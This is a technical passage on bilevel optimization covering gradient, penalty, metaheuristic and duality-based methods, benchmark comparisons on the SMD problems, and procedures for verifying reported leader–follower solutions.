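Suppose the follower has no constraints and f is smooth and strongly convex in y. His reply y(x) is then the only solution of ∇_y f(x,y) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to x gives

∇²_yx f + ∇²_yy f · y′(x) = 0, so y′(x) = −(∇²_yy f)⁻¹ ∇²_yx f.

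By the chain rule, the gradient of the leader's objective is

∇_x F + y′(x)ᵀ ∇_y F.

In practice, solving the linear system (∇²_yy f)v = ∇_y F and then computing ∇_x F − (∇²_yx f)ᵀv avoids inverting ∇²_yy f.

For example, a model with a single weight y might fit the training data best at y = 3 and the leader's data best at y = 2. The follower minimizes f = (y − 3)² + xy², where x ≥ 0 is a penalty on large weights, and the leader minimizes (y − 2)². The second derivative of f in y is 2 + 2x and the mixed derivative is 2y, so y′(x) = −y/(1 + x). At x = 0, the follower replies with y = 3 and y′ is −3, so the leader's gradient is 2(3 − 2)(−3) = −6. With a step size of 0.05, she moves to x = 0.3, where the reply is 2.31 and the gradient is −1.09, and then to x ≈ 0.355. The steps converge to x = 0.5, where the reply is y = 2 and the gradient is zero.

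### Where the gradient misleads

**Several valleys.** In Mirrlees's example, suppose the leader starts at x = 0.8, where the follower's reply is in the valley near 1. Gradient methods usually find each new reply by descending from the previous one, so they stay in this valley after x passes 1, even though it is no longer the deepest. The valley exists until x reaches about 2.90, so the method continues smoothly to the false optimum at (1.99, 0.895). The gradients don't show that the follower's best reply jumped to a different valley at x = 1.

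Whether it matters that the follower's solution is only a local optimum depends on who the follower is. A worker who sees a better option will take it, and the employer's contract will fail. In machine learning, the follower is often a training algorithm, and the leader wants good results from the weights it actually finds. If training keeps converging to the same local optimum, that may be the solution the leader needs.

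If the follower minimizes (y₁ + y₂ − x)², every pair that adds up to x is optimal. The matrix ∇²_yy f has no inverse, so the formula for y′(x) does not apply. Gradient descent still finds an optimal reply, but the reply depends on the starting point and may not be the one the leader prefers.

**Constraints that switch on or off.** Suppose the follower chooses y to minimize (y − x)² subject to y ≥ 0, and the leader chooses x to minimize (y − 1)². The follower's objective is strongly convex, but his reply, max(0, x), has a kink at x = 0. If the leader starts at x = −1, a small change in x has no effect on y, so her gradient is zero and she stops with an objective value of 1, although x = 1 would give 0. Differentiating the KKT conditions to get the implicit derivative treats the tight constraints as equalities, so the derivative is valid only while the same constraints stay tight.

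### Between strong convexity and no structure

Most guarantees for gradient methods assume that the follower's problem is strongly convex, which neural network training is not. *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker assumption that, for every x, ∇²_yy f is invertible wherever ∇_y f is zero. If these critical points also stay within bounds as x changes, their number and type never change, and each traces a smooth branch. A strongly convex follower has one branch. Mirrlees's example has three between x = 0.35 and x = 2.90, but two of them meet and vanish at each end of this range, so the condition holds only piecewise. The piecewise version holds for a generic semi-algebraic f.

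Under the full condition, Bolte and colleagues analyse a method that takes several gradient steps for the follower and then one for the leader. The leader's gradient is slightly wrong because the follower's descent is unfinished. With suitable step sizes, they prove that the method still finds an approximate solution to the relaxed problem, in which the follower may stop at any local minimum. Finding the right branch remains a separate problem, and the number of branches is usually unknown.

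Bolte and colleagues also study a simpler method that is popular in meta-learning. It fixes the number of the follower's steps and lets the leader choose their starting point z as well as x, so that ordinary software can minimize her objective over both. This almost removes the follower from the problem. Suppose he minimizes y²/2 and takes 50 steps of size 0.1. Each step multiplies y by 0.9, so the final y is about z/194. His true reply is 0, but a leader who wants y = 1 can get it by setting z = 194. They prove that the stationary points of this method are the same as if the leader controlled y directly. They also show that the method can still work, because the unwanted solutions are hard to reach in practice, as z = 194 suggests, and because it generally needs many iterations to move away from a well-behaved bilevel solution.

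### Penalizing the follower's loss

Instead of differentiating the reply, a penalty method lets the leader choose y herself and charges her for any loss to the follower. It minimizes

F(x,y) + γ(f(x,y) − φ(x)).

If the follower's reply z to x is unique, the feasible set does not depend on x, and f is smooth, the gradient of φ is usually just ∇_x f(x,z), because the change in z caused by a small change in x does not affect φ to first order. Each iteration can therefore improve z by descending on f, then take a gradient step in x and y. This requires no second derivatives or linear solves, which is a great advantage for large models.

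The penalty may never be exact. Let the leader minimize x² + (y − 1)² and the follower minimize (y − x)². The solution is x = y = 1/2, but the penalized problem gives

x = γ/(1 + 2γ), y = (1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 10, this gives x = 0.476 and y = 0.524, and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/γ. If the follower instead minimizes |y − x|, any γ of at least 1 gives exactly x = y = 1/2, because even a small deviation from his best reply then raises his objective in proportion to its size. Ye and Zhu's **partial calmness** condition describes the solutions for which some finite γ is enough, at least locally. As the first example shows, it can fail even when the follower's problem is strongly convex. Ye and Zhu later proposed adding the follower's first-order conditions to the value-function constraint, and Bai and colleagues report that partial calmness then holds generically if the leader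 has only one variable.

A penalty can handle a jump if φ is correct. In Mirrlees's example with γ = 3, the penalized problem has its optimum near (1, 0.97), close to the true one. As x increases past 1, the follower's loss from being in the wrong valley grows, and any γ above about 2.05 makes the penalty on this loss outweigh the leader's gain. But computing φ there requires finding the follower's global minimum. If z comes from a descent that starts in the same valley as y, the measured loss is close to zero and the method moves back towards the false optimum.

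To prove convergence, researchers therefore need to assume more about the follower. According to Bolte and colleagues, work on penalized formulations uses **uniform growth** conditions, which make the follower's loss increase at some minimum rate as y moves away from his response set. Mirrlees's follower violates this condition. Just to the right of x = 1, his loss at the bottom of the wrong valley is almost the same as at his best reply, although the two points are nearly 2 apart. Even when the condition holds, gradient steps on a nonconvex penalized objective are in general guaranteed to reach only an approximately stationary point, which may not be the leader's global optimum.

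## Metaheuristics and other methods without a guarantee

The methods in earlier sections need formulas for both players' objectives and constraints. Sometimes the leader has only a simulation, such as a traffic model that computes how drivers respond to a given set of tolls. A metaheuristic can still search for a good x, because it only needs a way to compare candidates. It returns the best point it has found, but gives no bound on how much better the optimum might be.

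### Nested search

Most metaheuristics for bilevel problems search over the leader's decisions and solve the follower's problem separately for each one. Mathieu, Pittard and Anandalingam published one of the first in 1994, with a genetic algorithm for the leader and linear programming for the follower. A typical version, from Sinha, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Bilevel Optimization based on Iterative Approximation of Multiple Mappings*, works roughly as follows:

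1. Draw 50 leader decisions at random. Solve the follower's problem for each and compute the leader's objective.
2. Choose parents by tournament, which means comparing randomly drawn members and keeping the better ones.
3. Combine the parents and add small random changes to get three new decisions, the offspring.
4. Solve the follower's problem for each of the offspring.
5. Draw two members of the population at random and compare them with the offspring. The best two of these five take the places of the two members drawn.
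6. Return to step 2 unless the population has stopped changing.

Particle swarms and differential evolution differ mainly in how they produce new candidates. In a particle swarm, each candidate moves towards the best point it has found and the best point any candidate has found. Differential evolution adds a multiple of the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps the result if it is better.

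All these methods solve the follower's problem many times. A search with 50 candidates per generation and 200 generations solves it 10,000 times. If each solve is a linear program that takes a hundredth of a second, the search takes under two minutes, but if each is a simulation that takes an hour, it takes more than a year. The computation multiplies if the follower's problem needs its own evolutionary search. *Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Single-Objective Bilevel Optimization* (Sinha, Malo and Deb, 2013) reports a median of 2,497 follower solves on one test problem with ten variables. Each solve took about 680 evaluations of the follower's objective, or 1.7 million in total.

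### Searching over the optimality conditions

If the follower's problem is convex, a metaheuristic can search over the KKT reformulation instead, with no inner search. If the follower's problem is linear, a candidate can specify whether the slack or the multiplier is zero for each of the follower's constraints. A linear program then finds the leader's best point for that candidate.

The running example has 16 such lists. Twelve are infeasible, two lead to the optimum at (3/7, 6/7), and two lead to the local optimum at (39/7, 3/7). Getting from the local optimum to the optimum requires changing at least two entries at once, because every list in between is infeasible. A genetic algorithm that changes one entry at a time would therefore get stuck at the local optimum.

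This approach also relies on the assumptions behind the KKT conditions. In an example from Sinha, Malo and Deb, the leader minimizes |x| + y − 1 and the follower minimizes x² + |y − eˣ|. The follower's objective is not differentiable at the best reply, which makes the problem difficult for most KKT-based methods. But the best reply, y = eˣ, is a smooth function of x, so solving the follower's problem for a few values of x is enough to approximate it.

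### BLEAQ step by step

Sinha, Malo and Deb built an algorithm on this observation and called it BLEAQ, for "bilevel evolutionary algorithm based on quadratic approximations". It tags the members of the population whose replies it trusts:

1. Draw 50 leader decisions at random, solve the follower's problem for each, and tag the members solved.
2. Take the best tagged member and two tournament winners as parents, and create two offspring.
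3. If there are enough tagged members, fit a quadratic function of x to each of the follower's variables. With five leader variables, each quadratic has 21 coefficients, and BLEAQ requires more than 26 tagged members to avoid overfitting.
4. Use the quadratics to predict the offspring's replies. Tag the offspring only if the mean squared error of the fit is below 0.001.
5. If there were too few members for a fit, solve the follower's problem for the offspring and tag them. Start from the reply of the nearest tagged member and use quadratic programming, with an evolutionary search as a fallback.
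6. Draw two members at random, compare them with the offspring, and put the best two of the four back.
7. Stop when the members are nearly identical. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the example with y = eˣ, suppose the solved cases are x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best-fitting quadratic is about 0.99 + 1.15x + 0.55x², with a mean squared error of 0.0014, so the offspring stay untagged. This is correct, because using the quadratic would put the leader's optimum at x ≈ −0.14, with a value of −0.016, while her true optimum is 0, at x = 0.

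The fit improves as the population gathers around the optimum. With five evenly spaced points from −0.5 to 0.5, the error falls to 0.00002, and BLEAQ tags the offspring without having solved the follower's problem for them. The leader's best value then appears to be −0.001, still slightly better than any value she can achieve.

### Results on the SMD test problems

Sinha, Malo and Deb also designed the SMD problems, which have become the standard test set for these methods. Each problem has an adjustable number of variables and separate terms that control how hard the follower's problem is and whether the players' interests conflict. The table compares BLEAQ with a nested search that uses an evolutionary algorithm for both players, on five-variable problems. It gives medians over 31 runs, and the error is the distance between the leader's value and the known optimum.

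| Problem | Follower's problem | Players' interests | Follower evaluations, nested | Follower evaluations, BLEAQ | Error, nested | Error, BLEAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD1 | convex | aligned | 1,693,710 | 110,366 | 0.0054 | 0.0067 |
| SMD2 | convex | opposed | 1,524,671 | 92,548 | 0.0015 | 0.0033 |
| SMD3 | many local minima | aligned | 1,443,053 | 128,493 | 0.0085 | 0.0092 |
| SMD4 | many local minima | opposed | 1,051,430 | 74,274 | 0.0081 | 0.0073 |
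| SMD5 | narrow curved valley | opposed | 1,825,140 | 127,961 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| SMD6 | infinitely many best replies | opposed | 2,398,020 | 125,833 | 0.0094 | 0.00001 |

BLEAQ needed 11 to 19 times fewer follower evaluations, with similar errors except on SMD6. On SMD1, it solved the follower's problem about a fifth as often, and each solve took about a third as many evaluations. So the learned replies account for only part of the gain. The rest comes from using fewer evaluations per solve, which a nested search could do too.

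The 2017 paper supports this, because its nested search uses sequential quadratic programming for the follower. Between the 2013 and 2017 papers, BLEAQ's advantage over nested search fell from 28-fold to sevenfold on the small problem TP3, and from about 11-fold to 2.5-fold on TP6. The stopping rule also changed, so the stronger baseline may not explain the whole drop.

Learning the reply fails when the follower has several best replies, because there is no single function to fit. To test this, Sinha, Lu and colleagues added two follower variables, p and q, to eight small problems. They added (p − q)² to the follower's objective and p² + q² to the leader's, so the follower is indifferent among all choices with p = q, while the leader wants both to be zero. Nested search and learning the reply failed on all eight problems. Learning the follower's value function φ worked except in some runs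 on one problem. It can handle several best replies because φ still has a single value at each x.

BLEAQ-II, an improved version of BLEAQ, fits models of both the follower's reply and φ, and uses whichever model fits better. It solved SMD1 to SMD8 with ten variables, and needed 52,866 follower evaluations on SMD1. The original BLEAQ failed on SMD6, SMD7 and SMD8 in these tests, although the 2013 paper had reported its smallest error on SMD6. No method in the comparison solved the ten-variable versions of SMD9 to SMD14, which combine local optima with tight constraints.

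### Errors that look like improvements

Suppose a nested search tries x = 3 in the running example, and the follower's solver stops early and returns y = 0. The search then records a leader value of 3, which is better than the true optimum of 39/7. The follower's optimal reply is actually y = 3, which gives the leader 21.

Such errors are easy to make here because the follower wants y to be large and the leader wants it to be small, so any feasible reply smaller than his best one makes her value look better. If the solver returned his smallest feasible y, her apparent value would beat 39/7 for every x between 3/7 and 30/7, which is three quarters of the range in which he has a reply. An error can also hide a violated constraint. At x = 2, his best reply, y = 4, violates the coupling constraint, but the wrong reply y = 1/3 satisfies it and gives the leader an apparent value of 4.

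Selection makes this worse, because picking the lowest of 10,000 reported values also tends to pick the largest error in the leader's favor. If one solve in 1,000 failed in this way, and the candidates were spread evenly over the range, the search would record seven or eight values better than the true optimum. One such value is enough to ruin the result if the algorithm always keeps its best member, because no correct candidate can displace it and later offspring will gather around it. Re-solving the follower's problem accurately at x = 3 exposes the error.

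The SMD test problems show when an inaccurate reply from the follower can make a solution look too good. Let e be the follower's loss, the amount by which his objective exceeds its minimum. In SMD1, the leader minimizes the sum of the squares of her own variables plus e, so a bad reply worsens her objective and selection removes it. In SMD2, she minimizes the same sum minus e, so a bad reply improves her objective by e. Sinha, Malo and Deb warn that an inaccurate reply in SMD2 may give her a value better than the true optimum.

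A search can fail even when every reply is exact. If a local search starts on the right-hand piece of the running example's feasible set, it stops at (39/7, 3/7), with value 57/7 ≈ 8.14. To find anything better, it would have to jump to an x between 3/7 and about 0.63, almost 5 units away. A random population has a better chance, but if 50 candidates are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 6, there is a 19% chance that none falls in this interval. A candidate elsewhere on the left-hand piece could still lead the search there if it survives long enough.

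### Saving follower solves

Recent methods try to reduce the computation used on candidates that the search will discard. *CR-BLEA* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to predict which of two leader decisions is better. Because the network learns from ordered pairs, 50 evaluated decisions provide 2,450 training examples. The search then solves the follower's problem only for the more promising half of each new generation.

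Xu and colleagues added this network to several existing algorithms and tested them on the first 12 SMD problems, with two leader variables and three follower variables. For two of the algorithms, the network reduced the total number of evaluations by about 33% on average, usually without loss of accuracy. On SMD6, the reduction was 7% for one and zero for the other. These counts don't include the time needed to train the network. Training time matters little if each evaluation is a slow simulation, but it could matter a lot if each evaluation is a simple formula.

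*Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation* (Ong and Akimoto, 2026) presents URA-CMA-ES, which instead stops the follower's solver early. The method uses only the order of the leader's candidates, so the follower's replies just need to be accurate enough to rank them. It improves all the replies in rounds and stops when the ranking has settled. With 20 leader variables, each generation has 12 candidates, which form 66 pairs, and the default setting stops once no more than nine pairs change order between rounds. The method also stores the results of earlier follower searches and starts each new search from the stored reply that is best for the follower.

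Ong and Akimoto compared it with two earlier nested methods on SMD problems with 20 variables per player. BL-CMA-ES solves each follower problem separately, while BOC shares candidate replies among them. The table gives the median number of follower evaluations over 20 runs. A method failed if fewer than half its runs got within 10⁻⁶ of the leader's optimal value.

| Problem | URA-CMA-ES | BOC | BL-CMA-ES |
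|---|---|---|---|
| SMD1 | 188,000 | 811,000 | 2,500,000 |
| SMD2 | 375,000 | 652,000 | 2,730,000 |
| SMD3 | 265,000 | 659,000 (unreliable) | 2,280,000 |
| SMD4 | 7,220,000 (unreliable) | failed | failed |
| SMD5 | 302,000 | 591,000 | 3,000,000 |
| SMD6 | failed | 506,000 | 1,960,000 |
| SMD7 | 1,610,000 | failed | failed |
| SMD8 | 1,680,000 | failed | failed |

This improves greatly on BLEAQ, which used 110,366 follower evaluations on a version of SMD1 one quarter the size and had an error of 0.0067. URA-CMA-ES fails on SMD6 because it keeps only one follower reply for each x, so it cannot break ties in the leader's favor. *BILBO* (2025), whose method fits statistical models to both players' objectives, reports the same weakness in the nested search it uses for comparison.

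Stopping early can make the search fail. Ong and Akimoto also tested URA-CMA-ES on 11 problems in which the players' objectives are exact opposites. It solved nine, but on one of the other two it stopped improving the replies too soon and ended with a median error of 39. It solved that problem when they turned early stopping off.

SMD2 shows a subtler sign of the same problem. The leader's value was within 10⁻⁶ of the optimum in at least three quarters of the runs, but the median error in the follower's objective was about 0.0001. Since the leader's objective is a sum of squares minus the follower's loss, both results are possible only if his loss almost exactly cancels the error in her decision. The error is tiny here, but a test based only on the leader's value would not detect it.

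### A heuristic that uses duality

For a linear follower, duality gives a heuristic that avoids false replies altogether. Kleinert and Schmidt (2021), in *Computing Feasible Points of Bilevel Problems with a Penalty Alternating Direction Method*, developed it for leaders with linear or quadratic problems, including ones with integer variables, and for followers with linear or quadratic problems. In the linear case, it takes the strong-duality reformulation and moves the difficult inequality into the leader's objective, which becomes

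F(x,y) + ρ·(dᵀy − (b − Cx)ᵀλ).

The term in parentheses is the follower's duality gap, which is zero only if y is a best reply. What remains are linear constraints, some on x and y and the others on λ. The objective still multiplies x by λ, so the method optimizes them in turn:

1. Fix λ and find the best x and y.
2. Fix x and y and find the λ that makes the gap smallest, which means solving the follower's dual.
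3. Repeat these two steps until nothing changes. If the gap is zero, stop. Otherwise, raise the penalty ρ and continue.

If both players' variables are continuous and the leader's objective is linear, every step is a linear program. In the running example, suppose the method starts at the relaxation's optimum, (3, 0), with ρ = 1. Step 2 gives λ = (0, 1, 0, 0) and a gap of 3. The penalized objective is then 6 at (3, 0) and 57/7 ≈ 8.14 at (39/7, 3/7), so the method stays at (3, 0). With ρ = 2, the value at (3, 0) rises to 9, and the method moves to (39/7, 3/7), a local optimum where the gap is zero, and stops. If it had started with λ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and ρ = 1, it would have gone straight to the true optimum, (3/7, 6/7).

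The starting point therefore matters, as it does for a metaheuristic. But the method can't return (3, 0) as a solution, because the gap there is 3. In general, it finds only a partial optimum, a point that neither step can improve on its own. It is still fast enough for large problems, and in tests its solutions were close to the global optimum on a large fraction of them. Kleinert and Schmidt say such heuristics can be used on their own or to give an exact solver good feasible points.

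### When a metaheuristic is worth using

Metaheuristics are easiest to justify when the follower is a simulation or when small changes in x make his reply jump. They select solutions by comparing values, so they don't need slopes. In Mirrlees's example, the leader's value gets much worse as x passes 1, so a nested search that solved the follower's problem globally would stay on the correct side. Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, point out that people often replace a complex bilevel problem with a simpler single-level one and accept a satisfactory solution. A metaheuristic that keeps the follower in the model may well find a better solution, even without a proof that it is optimal.

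The case for metaheuristics is much weaker when an exact method can use the problem's structure. The standard test problem TP4 is a linear bilevel problem with two leader variables and three follower variables. BLEAQ used about 15,000 evaluations on it and ended with a median error of 0.04 in the leader's value. The follower has six constraints, including the sign restrictions, so branch-and-bound would solve TP4 exactly with at most 127 small linear programs.

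Size alone is not a good reason to choose a metaheuristic either. The largest SMD problems above have 40 variables, while exact solvers have handled linear bilevel problems with thousands. Constraints are particularly difficult, and Ong and Akimoto left out the constrained SMD problems because black-box methods cannot solve them in high dimensions.

The SMD results may also overstate how well these methods work on practical problems. In SMD1 to SMD6, once the follower replies optimally and breaks any ties in the leader's favor, the leader's objective is the sum of the squares of her own variables, which is one of the easiest functions to minimize. The experiments with BLEAQ-II, CR-BLEA and URA-CMA-ES also stop a run when it gets close enough to the known optimum. A user who doesn't know the optimum would have to keep searching, and so would need more evaluations than reported. The baselines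 in these comparisons are other evolutionary methods, so the results don't show whether a gradient method or a global solver would have been faster.

Tuning is also difficult when the correct answer is unknown. Ong and Akimoto suggest a larger population or more stored replies for SMD4, and a later stopping point for the problem that needed more accurate replies. They could diagnose these failures because they knew the correct answers. On a new problem, a user sees only the best value found, and may not be able to tell whether the search succeeded or stopped too early.

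If an exact solver is available but slow, a metaheuristic can supply its starting point. Fixing the best x found and solving the follower's problem exactly gives a bilevel-feasible point, provided the follower's reply satisfies the leader's constraints. Branch-and-bound can use this point as its first incumbent, which helped on the larger problems in Júdice and Faustino's tests. A poor starting point does little harm, because the solver replaces the incumbent as soon as it finds a better one.

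## Checking a reported solution

Anyone can test a claim that a pair (x, y) is optimal without knowing which method produced the pair. Solving the follower's problem a few times shows whether the pair is bilevel-feasible. Checking optimality is much harder and usually requires a proof from the method that found the pair.

### The procedure

Begin by confirming that the pair satisfies every constraint of both players and gives the leader the value claimed. Then:

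1. Fix x, solve the follower's problem to global optimality and compare f(x,y) with the result, φ(x). If f(x,y) is larger by more than a small tolerance, y is not a best reply and the claim is false.
2. Keep x fixed, and first minimize and then maximize F(x,y) over the feasible replies with f(x,y) ≤ φ(x). The two results are the leader's values when the follower breaks ties for her and against her. The reported value should match the rule the model states. In the pessimistic version, every optimal reply must also satisfy the coupling constraints.
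3. Ask for a lower bound on the leader's optimum and compute the optimality gap. Without a bound, the claim is only that the point is feasible.
4. If the bound comes from a big-M model, solve the model again with a much larger M or with SOS1 branching. If the leader's value improves, the first M was too small.

In the earlier exercise with an indifferent follower, the reported solution might be (0, 0), with value 0. Step 2 gives 0 and 10, so the leader could lose 10 if the follower doesn't cooperate.

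Thürauf, Kleinert and colleagues (2025), in *BOBILib*, apply the feasibility part of this procedure to their library of problems with whole-number decisions, and discarded the few solver results that failed. They accept a reply if

|f(x,y) − φ(x)| / (10⁻¹⁰ + φ(x)) ≤ 10⁻⁴.

This formula needs absolute value signs around φ(x) in the denominator. As printed, the left-hand side is negative for almost any negative φ(x), so every reply passes. It would accept (3, 0) in the running example, where f is 0 and φ(3) is −3. A relative tolerance can also be too loose. If φ(x) is 20,000, a reply worse by 1 passes, and for a follower who chooses whole numbers, that may be a completely different decision.

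Most claims about large problems fall short at step 3. Two solvers with an hour each proved an optimum for 1,027 of the library's 2,654 problems. For another 1,175, they found a feasible point but did not prove it optimal.

### A correct claim and a false one

Suppose one person claims that (3/7, 6/7) solves the running example, and another claims that (4.5, 1.5) does. The second claim comes from a big-M model with M = 7.5, and the solver reported a gap of zero.

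| Check | (3/7, 6/7), value 39/7 | (4.5, 1.5), value 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints | satisfied | satisfied |
| Step 1: f(x,y) and φ(x) | both −6/7 | both −1.5 |
| Step 2: other best replies | none | none |
| Step 3: gap to the relaxation's bound of 3 | 2.57 | 10.5 |
| Step 4: value with M = 8 | 39/7 | 39/7 |

Both points are bilevel-feasible, so the first two steps don't distinguish between them. Step 4 shows that the second claim is false, but it doesn't prove the first claim, which still has a gap of 2.57.

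Splitting on the follower's two upper limits, as in the branch-and-bound search, gives a better bound that closes that gap. The two resulting linear programs have optimal values of 39/7 and 57/7, so no bilevel-feasible point can be better than 39/7. Anyone can check this proof by solving the two programs again.

An unchanged answer in step 4 is weak evidence if M has grown only a little. In Pineda and Morales's counterexample, raising the limit on the multipliers from 50 to 99 doesn't change the answer, but finding the true optimum requires a limit of at least 100. SOS1 branching is the better test because it doesn't require guessing a limit. If SOS1 branching isn't available, step 1 needs repeating on the answer found with the larger M, since a huge M can let the solver accept a follower's reply that isn't optimal.

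### Solving the follower's problem again

Step 1 is only as reliable as the solver used. At the false optimum in Mirrlees's example, (1.99, 0.895), a local solver that starts from y = 0.895 will stay there and seem to confirm the reported solution. If the follower's problem is nonconvex, this step needs a global solver or, failing that, a local solver run from many different starting points.

*Benchmarking Bilevel Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms* (Audet, Dijon and Diouane, 2026) calls the second solver a referee. The referee rejects a point if it finds a feasible reply better for the follower by more than a tolerance. This catches false solutions that seem to beat the true optimum, such as (3, 0) in the running example.

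Solving the follower's problem again at a reported point can show that the point is wrong, but can't certify that it's right, because the second solve may also miss a better reply. If the last point of a run fails this check, an earlier one may still be good, so one version of the procedure goes back through the earlier points until one passes.

Audet and colleagues tried this on three algorithms that used the same method for the leader and increasingly accurate solvers for the follower. Before the check, the three performed about equally well. Afterwards, the two with weaker solvers dropped sharply, and the third, Algo3, was clearly the best. The check used Algo3's own follower solver, which could have favored it, but Algo3 also ranked first in another test that was checked with an outside solver. The checks took less time than the original runs.

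Infeasible solutions are common even under a generous standard. *Levenberg-Marquardt method and partial exact penalty parameter selection in bilevel optimization* (2021) counted the solutions of 101 test problems (81.4%) as feasible. It accepted 74 of these because the follower's problem was convex and satisfied a constraint qualification. The rest had to pass a comparison that allowed a relative error of up to 5% in the follower's objective.

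### Why small errors matter more here

If a solver allows tiny constraint violations in an ordinary linear program, the optimal value changes by roughly the size of the violations times the multipliers. In a bilevel problem, a tiny error can also change the follower's decision, and a change that barely affects the follower's objective may greatly affect the leader's.

Suppose the follower minimizes 10⁻⁷y with y between 0 and 100, and the leader wants y to be large. The follower's best reply is y = 0, but a solver that accepts any reply within 10⁻⁶ of the follower's optimal value may return y = 10, an error ten million times the tolerance. Multiplying the follower's objective by 10⁷ leaves the best reply unchanged, but the same tolerance then allows y to be at most 10⁻⁶. Rescaling the follower's problem and solving it again is therefore a worthwhile check.

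### An example that looks harmless

Rescaling one objective won't always help. Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2022), in *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, construct a problem in which an arbitrarily small tolerance leads to an arbitrarily large error. The leader chooses x₁ and x₂ within fixed limits, all at least 1, and maximizes x₁ − 2u + v. The follower chooses u between 0 and x₁, v between −x₂ and x₂, and nonnegative y₁, …, yₙ. He maximizes

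y₁ − yₙ(x₁ + x₂ − u − v)

subject to y₁ + yₙ = 1/2 and yᵢ² ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for i = 1, …, n − 1.

The squares link each yᵢ to the next, so if yₙ were zero, all the earlier yᵢ would be zero too, and y₁ + yₙ couldn't equal 1/2. So yₙ is positive, and the follower loses something whenever u or v is below its upper limit. He therefore chooses u = x₁ and v = x₂. This gives the leader x₂ − x₁, so she should make x₁ as small and x₂ as large as possible.

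However, yₙ can be extremely small. With n = 6, the follower's best choice is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ will also accept

y = (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536, 0),

which violates only the last link of the chain, by 2⁻³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Now that y₆ is zero, u and v no longer affect the follower's objective, and he appears to be indifferent about them. The table shows what happens if x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 1 to 100.

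| How the follower's problem is solved | Leader's choice (x₁, x₂) | Value she expects | Value she gets from an exact follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly | (1, 100) | 99 | 99 |
| with the tolerance, optimistic | (100, 100) | 200 | 0 |
| with the tolerance, pessimistic | (1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

Raising the upper limits can make the errors arbitrarily large. A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem, since even 10⁻¹⁹ is too loose when n = 7.

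Nothing in the formulation looks suspicious. With n = 6, the follower has eight variables and 16 constraints, and every constraint coefficient is 1. The follower's feasible set is convex and satisfies Slater's condition, the exact reply is unique, and the problem has no coupling constraints.

Step 1 misses the error because the false reply changes the follower's objective by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Step 2 can reveal it if it includes nearly optimal replies. At (100, 100), replies within 10⁻⁶ of the follower's best value give the leader anything from −200 to 200. The leader's true value there depends on a difference of less than 10⁻⁷ in the follower's objective, and a real follower might not act on it either.

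### Which followers are exposed

The example relies on the follower's nonlinear constraints and on the products in his objective, which make his problem nonconvex. Global solvers for such problems are guaranteed to finish only if they are allowed to violate nonlinear constraints slightly. The simplex method, by contrast, solves a linear program without error in exact arithmetic.

Reported solutions are safer when the follower's problem is linear, even in ordinary arithmetic. For bounded problems without coupling constraints, Beck, Bienstock and colleagues prove that a nearly feasible solution is close to a truly bilevel-feasible one, provided that the follower's multipliers are close to a basic solution of the follower's dual problem. Both the distance and the difference in the leader's objective value are at most a constant times the tolerance. The constant depends on the problem's data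 and can be large, as in the example with 10⁻⁷y. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the nearby point is optimal.

It is an open question whether convex nonlinear followers can behave as badly as the nonconvex one. Followers who choose whole numbers are vulnerable to the same problem when a continuous leader variable enters their constraints, as in the earlier example where the follower rounds x up.

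### Test problems with known answers

A new method or software package should first solve problems whose answers are known. *BOLIB 2019*, by Zhou, Zemkoho and Tin, provides 173 such problems: 138 nonlinear, 24 linear and 11 "simple" ones, in which the follower's problem doesn't depend on the leader's decision. All 173 come with MATLAB code for the functions and their first and second derivatives, and most have a true or best-known value for both players. Two have no optimal solution, so they test whether a solver can detect this. Most of the problems have only a few variables, so they test correctness better than speed on large problems.

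Recorded answers need checking too. The library's table lists the follower's value in Mirrlees's problem as 0.06. With the objective stated earlier, the value is about −1.02 at the optimum and can't be positive for any positive x. Either the library uses a different formula or the entry is wrong. The newer Python and MATLAB version, described on PyPI's *BOLIB-3* page, automatically tests whether the recorded solutions are feasible.

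### Comparing methods fairly

Competing methods should run on the same machine with the same limits. Thürauf and colleagues gave each solver one hour, 32 GB of memory and one thread per problem. Problems that the single-level relaxation already solves are a weak test of a bilevel method. Restricting the test set to problems that every existing solver can finish leaves out the cases where one solver succeeds and another fails.

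For methods that evaluate a simulation, running time may matter less than the number of evaluations, and the count has to include both players. Audet and colleagues use

N = λ·(leader evaluations) + (follower evaluations),

where λ is the cost of a leader evaluation relative to a follower evaluation. They compared two algorithms on 67 BOLIB problems. The first looked better when they counted only leader evaluations, and the second looked better when they counted only follower evaluations. With both counts and λ = 100, the two were about equal. The number of complete follower solves is worth reporting separately, because it shows whether a method saves work by solving his problem less often or by stopping each solve earlier.

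Randomized methods need many runs with different seeds, because a method that finds the optimum only half the time still has a one in eight chance of finding it in all of its first three runs. The results should include the median and the share of runs that succeeded, both calculated after checking the follower's reply in each run. Otherwise, a run in which the follower's reply is not optimal may appear to be the best.
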